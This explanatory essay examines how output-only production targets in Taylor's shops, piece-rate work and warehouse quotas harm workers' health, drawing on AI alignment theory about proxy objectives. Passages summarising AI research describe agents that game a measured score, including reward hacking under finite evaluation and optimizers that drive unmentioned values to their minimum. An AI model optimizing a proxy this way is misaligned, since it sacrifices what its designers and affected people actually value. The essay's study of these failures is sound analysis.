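# Harm to workers from narrow production targets, and whether AI impact penalties would have caught it

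## How can a target harm people it does not mention?

A production target is an amount of output that an employer sets and then rewards or enforces, such as tons loaded in a day or items picked in an hour. Such targets are old and common, and they can raise output without hurting anyone. But a target that counts only output can harm workers because it doesn't measure their condition, and an employer can sometimes raise output by wearing them out.

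Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, study the same problem in software, and their terms fit a factory reasonably well. An *optimizer* is any person, firm or program that searches for the actions that score highest on a stated *objective*, the quantity it is supposed to raise. An *omitted quantity* is something people value that the objective leaves out, such as workers' health. A *side effect* is a change that results from pursuing the objective but is not part of it.

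In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) narrow "side effects" to those that would remain if an oracle gave the AI agent the best possible behavior for its stated reward. Applied to a workshop, this definition excludes injuries caused by a foreman botching a sensible instruction, since a better foreman would prevent them. It includes injuries that happen when a competent foreman carries out a bad instruction perfectly, because only a different instruction would prevent those.

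The industrial evidence comes from three settings. Under scientific management, which the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed in the late nineteenth century, managers timed each job with a stopwatch and used the results to set workers a daily task. Under a *piece rate*, the employer pays per unit produced instead of per hour, so workers earn more by working faster. Many warehouse employers now set a *warehouse rate*, or quota, which is the number of items they expect a worker to handle per hour.

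In Taylor's shops, the engineer and the firm that hired him optimized for the production target. Under a piece rate, the worker largely does this, and in a warehouse, the firm does it together with its tracking software. In all three settings, the target omits harm to workers. Official figures include part of this harm as *recordable injuries*, which in US law are work injuries that need more than first aid and that the employer must log. Much of the concern is about *musculoskeletal disorders*, which are damage to muscles, tendons, joints or nerves, often from repeated or forceful movement. These injuries can also be used to test one proposal from AI research, the *impact penalty*, which subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world.

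### Effort, rest and care draw on the same hour

A target can harm something it omits when protecting that thing uses the same resources, such as time, as meeting the target. When an employer counts only the boxes workers pick, their backs suffer because looking after them takes resources that could go to picking more boxes. This happens even though the employer doesn't want to hurt anyone and the count doesn't reward injuries.

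A picker spends part of each hour picking and the rest on things like resting, fetching a ladder, or waiting for a colleague to help with a heavy carton. If the picker handles four items a minute, fifty minutes of picking gives 200 items and leaves ten minutes for everything else, while sixty minutes gives 240 items and leaves none. Each minute of care lowers the count by four items, and the count doesn't include any benefit from that minute to offset the loss. An optimizer with that count as its objective therefore reassigns the minute to picking, and then the next one. Effort works in much the same way, except that the limit is the body's capacity to recover. A picker who moves faster within each minute needs more rest and has less time for it.

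This argument depends on the shared resource, because being left out of the target is dangerous for things that compete with it. A count of items also leaves out the color of the warehouse walls, but the walls stay as they were because neglecting them frees little or no picking time. Some omitted quantities even improve. Brighter lamps speed up picking and reduce eye strain, so a firm that cares only about items may still buy them.

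*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, describes this competition in Amazon's warehouses. Workers told the staff that they regularly bypassed Amazon's safety procedures to keep pace, for instance by not using a ladder properly or by lifting a heavy item without asking a teammate for help. According to the staff, workers gained nothing by meeting the quota but faced discipline that could end in dismissal if they missed it.

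The staff heard from nearly 500 current and former workers and conducted 135 interviews. The workers were answering a request for their experiences, and one party's staff wrote the document to argue a case. Amazon called its main premise "fundamentally flawed". The testimony is good evidence that workers trade care for speed in the way the arithmetic suggests, but weak evidence of how often they do it.

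### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) turned the reasoning about shared resources into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human relies on a robot to change the world. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the human wants more of. The human cannot write them all down, so the robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The remaining attributes are "unmentioned", so they are omitted quantities in the sense above.

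The result needs these assumptions:

- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. More of anything uses up some of the common budget.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increases in each attribute that it mentions.
- The robot optimizes completely, pushing the proxy toward the highest value that any feasible state allows, and the state of the world converges to some end point.

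Theorem 1 then states that every unmentioned attribute k sits at its minimum, bₖ, at that end point.

To prove this, suppose the process settles at a state where some unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute by a small amount ε frees some of the budget, because C strictly increases in every attribute. The freed budget can then be used to raise a mentioned attribute by some small amount δ. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, because the proxy depends only on the mentioned attributes. The robot could therefore still improve the proxy, which contradicts the supposition that the process had settled. In the simplest case, the picker's hour, the attributes are minutes of picking and minutes of care, C is their sum minus sixty, and the process ends at sixty minutes of picking.

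The theorem concerns the end point, and outcomes can improve for a while before reaching it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the objective. In their simulation, the total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, while the proxy objective keeps rising. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. Early gains from a new target are therefore poor evidence that the target is safe.

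The theorem also does not establish that the end point is worse than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result is unsurprising and that the outcome may not even be suboptimal. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model. Let x be happiness and y beauty, let the value of a state be x + y, and let resources limit the two by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below zero. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if the start is x = 2 and y = 2, even though all the beauty is lost.

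To show that minimizing an unmentioned feature makes things worse, Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Workers' health seems to meet this condition easily, since few people would accept a workforce in which everyone is disabled, however many parcels it handled. But the condition doesn't cover the smaller declines in health that real workplaces produce, and the theorem is a long-run result that doesn't show how fast the decline comes.

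### Workers who neglect what nobody measures

Three decades earlier, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had studied a human version of the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. In their factory example, the employer wants both high volume and good quality. If volume is easy to count but quality is hard to measure, paying by the piece can raise volume and lower quality. If the employer finds a way to secure quality, the worker may instead run the machines too hard or skimp on maintenance.

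In the central version of the model, the worker divides attention among tasks, and the burden of the work depends only on the total attention given. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker puts attention where it earns the most, and attention to an unmeasured task earns nothing. So any bonus, however small, leads the worker to put all their attention into the measured task. With no bonus the worker still makes some effort, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to work up to a point without extra pay. The worker is then content to divide that effort as the employer asks. If the job is worthless to the employer without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer could measure the other task well.

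When effort on one task takes less away from the other, the employer should reduce the bonus rather than remove it. Suppose the employer can measure output without error, and a little more effort is worth B₁ to the employer on output and B₂ on the unmeasured task. The best bonus per unit of effort is then B₁ − kB₂, where k is the amount of unmeasured effort that one extra unit of measured effort displaces. A larger k lowers the bonus and can make it negative. If the tasks help each other, as when lamps help both eyes and output, k is negative and the bonus should be larger.

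The model does not quite predict that piece rates injure workers, because the neglected things in it, quality and machinery, belong to the employer. The worker's own fatigue and pain are part of the cost of effort, and the fixed part of the wage includes compensation for that cost. A worker who knew what the pace would do to her shoulder, and who could turn the job down, would either be paid enough to accept the damage or go elsewhere.

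The multitask model explains injuries to workers only if one adds some fact about what workers know and what choices they have. Without such a fact, the model even supports an argument that piece rates should be fairly safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees, who use the firm's assets, with contractors, who own theirs. Strong bonuses suit contractors, because someone who owns a truck already has a reason to look after it. By analogy, a worker owns her body and has a reason to slow down before she gets hurt. The analogy weakens if the injury appears years after the work that caused it, or if she badly needs this week's money. It weakens a good deal more if the employer enforces a quota with dismissal, because she then has little say over the pace.

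A recent application to AI gives a milder result than either the theorem or the all-or-nothing version of the multitask model. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider an agent with a fixed amount of effort that partly follows its score and partly shares its designer's real goal. They prove that the unmeasured dimensions of its work never get more effort than the designer would choose, and generally get less. But if the first bit of effort on each dimension is productive enough, every dimension gets some. This seems closer to an ordinary workplace, where supervisors care somewhat whether people get hurt.

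### Health is partly inside the objective

The theorem also does not fully apply to workers' health for a more basic reason. Its proof assumes that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees resources that can increase a mentioned one. That is often true of rest breaks, but it is true of health only up to a point, because a picker with a torn shoulder cannot pick that week. Below some level of health, a further decline reduces what the warehouse can produce. In the model's terms, C no longer strictly increases in every attribute, because production depends on health as well as competing with it for resources.

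A firm that counts only output therefore has some reason to keep its workers fit. It will raise the pace until the output gained from a little more speed equals the output lost to the extra injuries, so workers' health need not fall to its minimum. The pace it settles on depends on how much output it loses per injury, which can be very little if it can replace injured workers quickly.

This makes the problem more one of weights than of omission. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using a model close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Their agent's objective rises with every attribute people care about, and it can be wrong only in the rate at which it trades one attribute for another. On the frontier of feasible states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that every point on this frontier, including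 the one people would like least, is the top choice of some such objective.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent serves as many meals as the budget allows and gives up satisfaction entirely. They stress that they prove such objectives exist but have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. There is less uncertainty about a firm that counts output, since the weight it gives an injury is the output lost because of it.

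### An invented warehouse

A simple example shows how small that weight can be. The numbers are made up and are not estimates for any real warehouse.

A firm keeps 100 picking posts filled for a 50-week year, which comes to 5,000 worker-weeks. It can set one of four rates: 200, 250, 300 or 350 items an hour. Injuries rise with the rate, and rise faster at the top. Each injured worker leaves, the post stands empty for one week, and then a replacement starts at full speed. The firm pays nothing for hiring, training or compensation. Its objective is net output, meaning the average number of items per hour from each post once the empty weeks are taken off:

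net output = rate × (1 − injuries ÷ 5,000)

| Rate (items per hour) | Injuries per year per 100 workers | Items per hour lost to empty posts | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.12 | 199.9 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.25 | 249.8 |
| 300 | 9 | 0.54 | 299.5 |
| 350 | 16 | 1.12 | 348.9 |

The optimizer picks a rate of 350 items an hour. Compared with the slowest rate, output is about 75 percent higher and injuries are more than five times as frequent. The last step, from 300 to 350, adds seven injuries a year for every 100 workers. Those injuries reduce output by 0.58 items an hour at each post, while the faster pace adds 50.

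This objective includes health, since every injury lowers the score, but gives it very little weight. The firm would prefer a rate of 300 to one of 350 only if each injury caused more than 86 weeks of lost work, rather than the one week in the example. If the firm could also set a rate of 400, it would reject that rate only if injuries there exceeded about 640 a year per 100 workers, or more than six a year per post.

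## What did scientific management do to the workers it timed?

The firm in the invented warehouse counts injuries only as lost work. Frederick Taylor claimed that his engineers would find out how much a well-suited man could do every day for years and still thrive, and would set the task at that level. This would make health a limit on the pace instead of a small deduction from output. The surviving evidence suggests that firms using his method seldom checked this limit. That evidence is good on workers' loss of control over their jobs and on their resentment, fair on fatigue, and poor on injury.

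### From the stopwatch to the daily task

Taylor came to scientific management through a fight over piece rates. As a young gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company, he spent about three years trying to make machinists produce more by dismissing men, lowering wages and cutting the pay per piece. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, admitted that in the machinists' place he would have resisted too, since they would have worked harder for the same earnings. He put much of the blame on managers, who didn't know how long a job ought to take.

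His remedy was *time study*, which means timing the separate motions of a job in order to set a standard time for the whole. It works roughly like this:

1. An observer divides the job into small motions. For shoveling, Taylor's assistants separated the push into the pile from the swing and throw.
2. The observer times each motion repeatedly under the conditions that affect it. The shoveling studies covered dirt, wood and iron floors, and throws of various lengths and heights.
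3. Planners remove wasted motions, choose the tools, allow for rest and add up the remaining times to get a day's task.
4. Managers plan the work at least a day ahead. In most cases they give each worker written instructions covering the task, the method and the time allowed.
5. A worker who does the task properly and on time earns 30 to 100 percent more than ordinary wages.

One way to pay the extra was Taylor's *differential rate*, a high price per piece for workers who meet the task and a low one for those who miss it. Suppose the task is 100 pieces, and the firm pays 4 cents each to workers who reach it and 3 cents each to those who don't. A worker who makes 99 pieces earns $2.97, and one who makes 100 earns $4.00. The last piece is worth $1.03, compared with 4 cents under an ordinary piece rate, so a tired worker just short of the task has a strong reason to keep going. But Taylor did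 not think the system depended on this scheme. In his 1903 paper *Shop Management*, he accepted that a firm could be well run on day wages or ordinary piecework.

### Forty-seven tons of pig iron

Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania at the time of the Spanish-American War. About 75 men there loaded pig iron, crude iron cast in blocks called pigs. Each man picked up a pig weighing about 92 pounds, carried it up a sloping plank and dropped it in a railroad car. The men loaded an average of 12½ long tons each per day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and were paid $1.15 a day. Taylor decided that a first-class man should load 47 or 48 long tons a day.

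Taylor and his colleagues watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four strong men and approached one, whom Taylor called Schmidt. They offered him $1.85 a day if he would do exactly what a man with a watch told him, including when to lift, walk and sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons. According to Taylor, Schmidt hardly ever failed to load that much over the next three years, and other men joined him until all the work was done at that rate.

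Output per man had risen by 280 percent and pay by about 60 percent, so the wage cost of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents. Taylor reported paying 3.9 cents a ton, which comes to $1.85 for 47½ tons, so his most famous case seems to have used an ordinary piece rate rather than the differential one.

Taylor openly explained that he got Schmidt to agree by keeping the conversation on the high wage, to draw his attention away from work that Taylor thought he would otherwise have considered impossibly hard. In the multitask model from the previous section, a worker has some protection if he knows what a job will do to his body and can turn it down. Taylor's way of recruiting weakened that protection.

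Taylor did have a rule for rest. His engineers had first looked for a link between the mechanical work a man did and how tired he became, and found none. Some jobs exhausted a man at an eighth of a horsepower, while others tired him no more at half a horsepower. Carl Barth, a mathematician in the group, then found that a man doing heavy lifting could be under load for only part of the day, and that the share depended on the weight. It was 43 percent for a 92-pound pig of iron and 58 percent for a 46-pound half-pig. (A footnote in Taylor's book gives 42 percent for the full pig.) Taylor thought that without enforced breaks Schmidt would have worn himself out by noon.

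The men spent much of their time "free from load" returning for the next pig. By Taylor's figures, they spent about 250 minutes of a 600-minute day carrying pigs an average of 36 feet to the car. Walking back empty-handed at the same speed would take about another 250 minutes, leaving around 100 minutes for stooping to pick up 1,156 pigs and for sitting down. Many of the men ran part of the way, which would have left them somewhat more time.

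### A limit that was hard to test

Taylor wrote that the method never required a man to work at a pace "injurious to his health", and that a man well suited to his job would thrive at it for many years. In terms of the theorem on omitted attributes, he was claiming that health was not an omitted attribute.

Taylor's claim depends heavily on the words "well suited". Only about one man in eight in the pig-iron gang was physically able to load 47½ tons a day. Taylor said that almost all of the others quickly got different jobs at Bethlehem, which would have spared them the pace. But if a man had broken down at 47½ tons, Taylor could have concluded that the man was unsuited to the work and left the task unchanged, so it is hard to see what injury would have counted against the claim.

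Taylor gave no figures for injury or illness. When Bethlehem's managers applied task work to the yard laborers, they cut the number of men from between 400 and 600 to about 140, and the average load each man handled rose from 16 to 59 tons a day. Taylor described an inquiry into the condition of those 140 men, which found that only two were said to be drinkers and that many were saving money. He did not discuss the health of the men who no longer worked in the yard.

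The pig-iron story is unreliable. In *Taylor's Pig Tale*, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni (1974) compared it with a June 1899 report by two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, and concluded that much of the published account was fiction. The assistants had timed a picked group of men loading at top speed for a short period, projected the result over a full day and subtracted a flat percentage for rest and delays. The task did not come from Barth's law. Nobody had shown that the resulting pace was safe, though it might have been.

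Schmidt was a real person. Archivists identify him as Henry Knolle in *Box 108*, a list of papers about Taylor at Stevens Institute of Technology, and the papers include letters from 1913 and 1914 about who he was. Some of the story's embellishments may not have been Taylor's. According to *Letter to the Editor*, a published letter on how the book came together, his associate Morris Cooke developed the pig-iron story from Taylor's talks "in the manner of a reporter adding color to a dull story".

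### The strike at Watertown

The best-known protest against time study took place at Watertown Arsenal, an army workshop near Boston, where General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, had introduced Taylor's system. Army officers had already tried it in some arsenals with almost no resistance, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike.

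In August 1911 a molder in the arsenal's foundry refused to let an observer time him. The managers dismissed him, and the other molders walked out for about a week. In a petition they called the stopwatch humiliating and un-American. They were skilled men who resented being watched and did not want someone else to decide how long their work should take. The timing had barely begun in the foundry, so the strike is good evidence that the molders resented it, but not that the pace injured them.

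A special committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the former miner and union official William B. Wilson, then investigated. Its hearings, published as *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*, ran from October 4, 1911 to February 12, 1912, and Taylor was among the witnesses. Wilson's seven-page *Report* (1912) recommended no legislation for the time being. However, his *Report favoring H. 25305* supported a bill that would have prohibited managers from timing government employees' movements between the start and the end of a job.

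Congress took up a ban again in February 1915, and this time attached it to the army and navy spending bills. The clause stopped the government from using the money to pay any manager who timed an employee's work with a stopwatch or similar device. It also barred bonuses on top of regular wages, except as rewards for useful suggestions. Congress kept renewing the restriction and dropped the last of it in 1949.

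The ban did not apply to private firms. In government workshops, it covered only a way of measuring work and a way of paying for it, so a foreman could still judge the pace by eye and demand a faster one. The ban made sense as a response to the molders' complaint, but it would have been an odd way to prevent injuries.

### What Hoxie found in the best shops

The closest thing to an independent test came from Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago. He worked for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations (1915), which published a summary of his findings. Over more than a year, he examined 35 shops and consulting firms with two advisers, Robert Valentine for employers and John Frey for labor, and all three agreed on the results. Authorities including Taylor, H. L. Gantt and Harrington Emerson, all leaders of the movement, had recommended nearly all the shops as the best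 examples of their work.

Hoxie and his advisers concluded that the movement's claims about fatigue "seem to break down completely". They found no fatigue studies under way in any shop. The men who timed the workers should have carried out such studies, but they were mostly indifferent to the subject or ignorant of it. Only one shop had regular rest periods on any scale. Some managers watched their workers' health and adjusted the work, but they relied on common sense, as a considerate foreman might anywhere.

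The standard times were not very scientific either. The investigators counted seventeen sources of variation in time studies, any one of which could greatly change the result. In some shops, the time-study observers had obviously timed unusually fast workers. These observers usually earned little more than a good mechanic and had hardly any say in how the shop ran. A worker who thought a task was too hard still had to argue against a figure that managers presented as fact.

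The investigators had a strong impression that workers were not, in general, "overspeeded", or driven too hard, although they saw some undoubted cases, particularly among women and girls. They also saw nothing in the method to prevent overspeeding where a faster pace was possible and profitable. Some shops were excellent on safety and sanitation, while others flagrantly broke safety rules.

This evidence has two biases. The shops were the movement's best, so conditions elsewhere were probably worse. They had also weeded out workers who could not keep up, so an investigator who interviewed those who remained would tend to underestimate what the pace did to those who left. The published summary has no injury counts that could correct for this.

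Josephine Goldmark, a researcher for the National Consumers' League, had worried about this kind of neglect in *Fatigue and Efficiency* (1912), which gathered medical and factory evidence in support of laws limiting working hours. She saw promise in a method that studied effort so closely, but warned that employers could use it to drive people harder. Her evidence mainly concerns long hours, on which scientific management had little effect. Except under a few unusually conscientious employers, the shops Hoxie studied worked the same hours as others in their industry and area.

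According to the Commission, firms neglected the limit largely for economic reasons. A firm often hired an expert when it was in financial trouble and wanted more output quickly. It might then part with the expert halfway through and use the unfinished methods crudely. Even good experts complained that managers had overruled them. Careful studies cost money, and on a new or complicated job they could use up the profit. So the firm paying for the work had little reason to find the limit that Taylor's theory included.

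The evidence on control is much stronger, because the investigators could see the changes directly. Managers collected craftsmen's knowledge and handed it back in pieces, as each task required. Jobs became narrower, and workers became easier to replace. Without a union, workers had no real voice in setting tasks, wages or conditions, and managers generally decided dismissals. But Hoxie and his advisers thought the unions had exaggerated the harshness of discipline, and they found that relatively unskilled workers were generally earning more than ever before.

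### What wartime factories showed about fatigue

Better measurements of fatigue came from Britain during the First World War, when a government committee studied the health of munitions workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted some of the committee's memoranda for American employers in *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories*. The committee aimed to get the most output over months or even years while protecting workers' health, so it had more reason to care about exhaustion than a firm that needed results by the end of the quarter.

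In *Industrial Fatigue and Efficiency* (1921), H. M. Vernon, a physician and one of the main investigators, followed the committee in treating fatigue as a reduced capacity for work rather than a feeling of tiredness. Men at one government ordnance factory lost 7.0 percent of their time to sickness when they worked more than 63 hours a week, and 4.0 percent when they worked 54. Women there lost 4.3 percent at 54 hours and 2.8 percent at about 44.

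These differences are large, but they come from comparing periods in one factory, and other things may have changed along with the hours. Vernon warned that sickness often depends heavily on causes other than fatigue, and he trusted output figures more. In fuse-making, shorter hours could raise total output once workers had adjusted to them. Where that happened, the old hours had been too long even for an employer who cared only about production.

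Errors were another sign of fatigue. Vernon cited a study of four typesetters, whose hourly errors nearly tripled between the second and last hours of the morning, while their output fell. After a two-hour dinner break, errors dropped to their lowest level of the day. By late afternoon, output had fallen well below the morning's. Four men is a tiny sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if rest restores the ability to work.

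Osborne's study of women making shells, *The Output of Women Workers in Relation to Hours of Work*, pointed out that a worker's speed can rise more than her output. A machine controlled most of the time per shell, so a small rise in output required a large rise in the speed of the handwork. In an invented example, a piece needs eight minutes of machining and two of handling. If output rises by about 5 percent, each piece takes 9½ minutes. The machining still takes eight, so the worker has 1½ minutes for the handling and must work a third faster. Osborne found considerable fatigue on the long shifts, but cautioned that the individual records were not entirely consistent.

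Accidents are harder to interpret, because they can rise with either fatigue or speed. Vernon treated the speed of production as a separate cause. In a wartime study of a fuse factory, he found that women had about two and a half times as many accidents on a twelve-hour day as they later had on a ten-hour day. This is some of the best evidence from the period that working arrangements affected injuries, but it concerns the length of the day. Vernon left scientific management out of his book because he had little first-hand knowledge of it.

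His book does show the risk of setting a task from a few observations. One bobbin winder whose output he quoted averaged 164 an hour in the evening spell on one day and 301 in the same spell the next day. An observer who came only on the second evening would have recorded almost twice the pace of the first.

### The missing injury records

Employers and officials counted accidents in these years, but seldom in a way that shows whether timed workers were hurt more often. Vernon reproduced American figures for the iron and steel industry from 1910 to 1914, covering the equivalent of about 1.3 million people working full time for a year. There were 177 accidents a year for every 1,000 full-time workers, with rates of 138 in the heavy rolling mills and 365 among men putting up steel structures. The statisticians sorted the accidents by department, not by whether managers had timed the work or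 paid a bonus for speed.

Comparing accidents before and after a firm adopted Taylor's system would not have shown whether the system increased injuries either. At one steelworks with about 6,000 employees, the accident rate fell from 370 in 1900 to 115 in 1913, as managers rebuilt parts of the plant and organized safety work. An improvement that large could easily have hidden a moderate increase in injuries from a faster pace.

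Slow damage to backs and joints is even harder to trace. Vernon noted that harm to health could take months or years to appear, and that it was usually hard to tell whether fatigue or bad working conditions had caused it. Sprains are the closest thing to musculoskeletal disorders in his accident figures. Women in the fuse factory had fewer cuts, burns and eye injuries than men but 1.7 times as many sprains, which may mean that some of the work strained them more. But this comparison of women with men doesn't show whether faster work caused more sprains.

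Nobody seems to have followed timed workers and similar untimed workers for long enough to compare their injuries. The historical record therefore cannot show that Taylor's tasks injured many people, but it also gives no good reason to believe his assurance that they didn't. Modern studies of pay by output use better injury records.

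## Does paying by the piece injure people?

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that workmen on generous piece rates tend "to overwork themselves, and to ruin their health" within a few years. Modern research partly supports him. Manual workers on piece rates get hurt more often than similar workers on hourly pay, and the difference generally remains when researchers follow the same people or workplaces over time. But some of the largest published estimates are very uncertain, and the true effect may be much smaller than in simple comparisons.

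A piece rate rewards hurrying, and Taylor's differential rate rewarded it most when a worker was just short of the daily task. But workers also have reason to protect themselves, so theory alone can't predict how many will get hurt. Even if more of them do, they aren't necessarily worse off overall, because piece rates usually bring higher earnings.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Employers tend to use piece rates where output is easy to count, which often means repetitive manual work. That work may be dangerous under any form of pay.

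Workers also choose jobs partly for the pay. Strong, quick people can earn more on piece rates and may be less easily injured, so their presence would hide some of the harm. People who like taking risks may also choose piece rates, and they would probably have more accidents in any job.

Injured workers may move to easier jobs, which epidemiologists call the *healthy worker effect*. In an invented example, 100 people start on piece rates and 100 on hourly pay. Over a year, 20 of the first group and 10 of the second develop bad backs, so piece rates double the risk. Ten of the injured piece-rate workers then switch to hourly jobs. A survey at the end of the year would find bad backs in 10 of 90 piece-rate workers (11 percent) and 20 of 110 hourly workers (18 percent), so piece rates would look safer.

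Finally, piece-rate workers may not report some injuries because they lose money while visiting the nurse. Company records may therefore miss more of their injuries than those of hourly workers.

The table shows how well different research designs deal with these problems.

| Design | Piece rates go with dangerous jobs | Workers choose or leave piece rates | Workers hide injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
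| Survey of different people at one time | Partly, if researchers record the hazards | No | Partly, if employers don't see the answers |
| Workplace before and after a change of pay | Yes, if the work stays the same | Mostly, if the same people stay | Not if it relies on company records |
| Same people followed as their pay changes | Mostly, if they stay in the same job | Yes, for lasting traits such as strength | Partly, if employers don't see the answers |
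| Random assignment to a form of pay | Yes | Yes | Yes, if researchers measure the body directly |

### Comparing different workers

Most of the evidence comes from comparisons within one occupation or industry. Johansson, Rask and Stenberg reviewed more than 30 articles in 2010. *Performance-Related Pay*, a handbook chapter by Bender and Skåtun, reports that nearly all of those articles showed at least a correlation between piece rates and injuries. This agreement could still be misleading, because studies with the same weakness can make the same error.

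In a five-year study of an Indian fertilizer plant, Saha and colleagues found that piece-rate workers were 1.7 to 4.3 times as likely to have accidents as workers on time rates. The piece-rate workers were also temporary, so they may have had less training or worse tasks. Monaco and Williams had better controls in their study of American truck drivers. After allowing for training, type of vehicle and miles driven, they found that drivers paid by the hour had fewer accidents than those paid by the mile.

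The evidence from the furniture industry is less clear. Laflamme and Arsenault (1984), in *Rémunération, postes de travail et accidents*, found average accident rates of 19.5 percent for pieceworkers and 13.9 percent for salaried workers, a gap that chance could easily explain. Rates varied much more by job, from 7.4 percent for sawyers to 36.3 percent for laborers. Comparing pieceworking laborers with salaried sawyers would therefore have shown a huge difference in accident rates, but one due mostly to the job rather than the pay.

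Some of the newer figures come from garment workers in Asia. *Piece Rate, Productivity and Occupational Health in the Global Economy* (2021) found that pieceworkers in Cambodia reported far more injuries than other workers, with an odds ratio of 5.87. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk when the outcome is common. If 10 percent of the other workers had been injured, this ratio would mean that about 39 percent of the pieceworkers had been, roughly four times the rate. The paper's results for other kinds of ill health were mixed. *Pay Matters*, which covers 109 Vietnamese factories between 2010 and 2014, reports smaller odds ratios of 1.38 to 1.81 for worse physical and emotional health.

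The best broad survey is European. *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) used its interviews from 2000 and 2005 with 33,501 private-sector employees in 31 countries. About 13 percent of them earned piece rates or similar productivity payments. Of these, 14.4 percent said their work had injured them, compared with 7.5 percent of the others.

Much of that raw gap could come from differences in the work, so Bender and colleagues focused on the 12,860 manual workers. They compared people of similar age, sex, occupation and industry, then adjusted for nine hazards, including noise, fumes, heavy loads and tiring positions. Piece-rate workers were still 5.7 percentage points more likely to report an injury, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.8 to 8.6 points. Among non-manual workers, the gap was only 1.4 points before these extra controls. Piece rates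 were also more strongly associated with back and muscle problems than with damage to sight or hearing, as one would expect if physical effort were the cause.

The gap was 8.1 points among manual workers who could set their own pace and the order of their tasks, and 4.2 points among those who could not. If piece rates were merely more common in dangerous jobs, there would be little reason for the gap to be larger among workers who are free to speed up.

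Working at high speed was associated with more injuries, but adjusting for speed and long days reduced the piece-rate gap only from 6.3 points to 5.5. Workers' own descriptions of their pace may be too crude to measure the extra effort. Piece-rate workers may also have skipped breaks, maintenance or minor treatment, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

To account for workers' choice of jobs, Bender and colleagues also used an *instrument*, something that makes piece rates more likely but shouldn't affect injuries in any other way. Their instrument was whether a job had precise quality standards, because employers who pay by the piece need to stop workers from sacrificing quality. The estimated increase in the injury rate was 23.9, apparently in percentage points, which seems too large to take literally because the entire rate among manual workers was 14.7 percent. Jobs with precise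 standards may differ from others in ways that affect injuries, and the researchers had only indirect ways to check. The result is some evidence that workers' choice of jobs doesn't explain the gap, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

The survey missed people whose injuries had forced them out of work, so it may have understated the harm, particularly if piece rates cause severe injuries.

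*Associations between Wage System and Risk Factors for Musculoskeletal Disorders* (Ajslev, Persson and Andersen, 2015) surveyed 456 male construction workers from 81 work gangs in Denmark about exertion, time pressure, fatigue and pain under three forms of pay. Men whose pay depended on their gang's output rated their exertion 1.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 11 than men on hourly or monthly pay (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.64). About 41 percent of the men paid by gang output said they could rarely or never work at an easy pace and still finish their work, compared with 25 percent of those on time-based pay.

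Yet the groups did not differ in how often they felt pain or how tired they were in general. The extra effort may have done little harm. But the men had been in their jobs for only about three years on average, and those who couldn't stand the pace may have left gang-based pay. Ajslev and colleagues surveyed the men only once and had no information on who had left, so they could not tell these possibilities apart.

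Under gang pay, each man receives only a share of what his extra effort earns, which could weaken his incentive to hurry. Social pressure seems to have made up for this in the Danish gangs. Ajslev and colleagues cite earlier research in which acceptance by the gang often depended on showing physical strength and protecting the group's earnings. A man who slowed down to save his back would therefore have reduced his workmates' earnings as well as his own.

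### When Swedish loggers moved to hourly pay

Swedish forestry provides a better test because whole companies changed how they paid loggers. After a wildcat strike in 1975, many replaced piece rates with hourly pay. Bender and colleagues report that Carin Sundström-Frisk found significantly higher accident rates under piece rates. A study for Sweden's Work Environment Fund found 30 percent fewer accidents and 35 percent less lost time under hourly pay.

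The loggers did not individually choose the new pay, and they still cut trees with chainsaws. Reporting bias probably doesn't explain the fall in accidents either. An hourly worker loses less than a piece-rate worker by stopping to report an injury, so the switch to hourly pay should have raised the number of recorded accidents.

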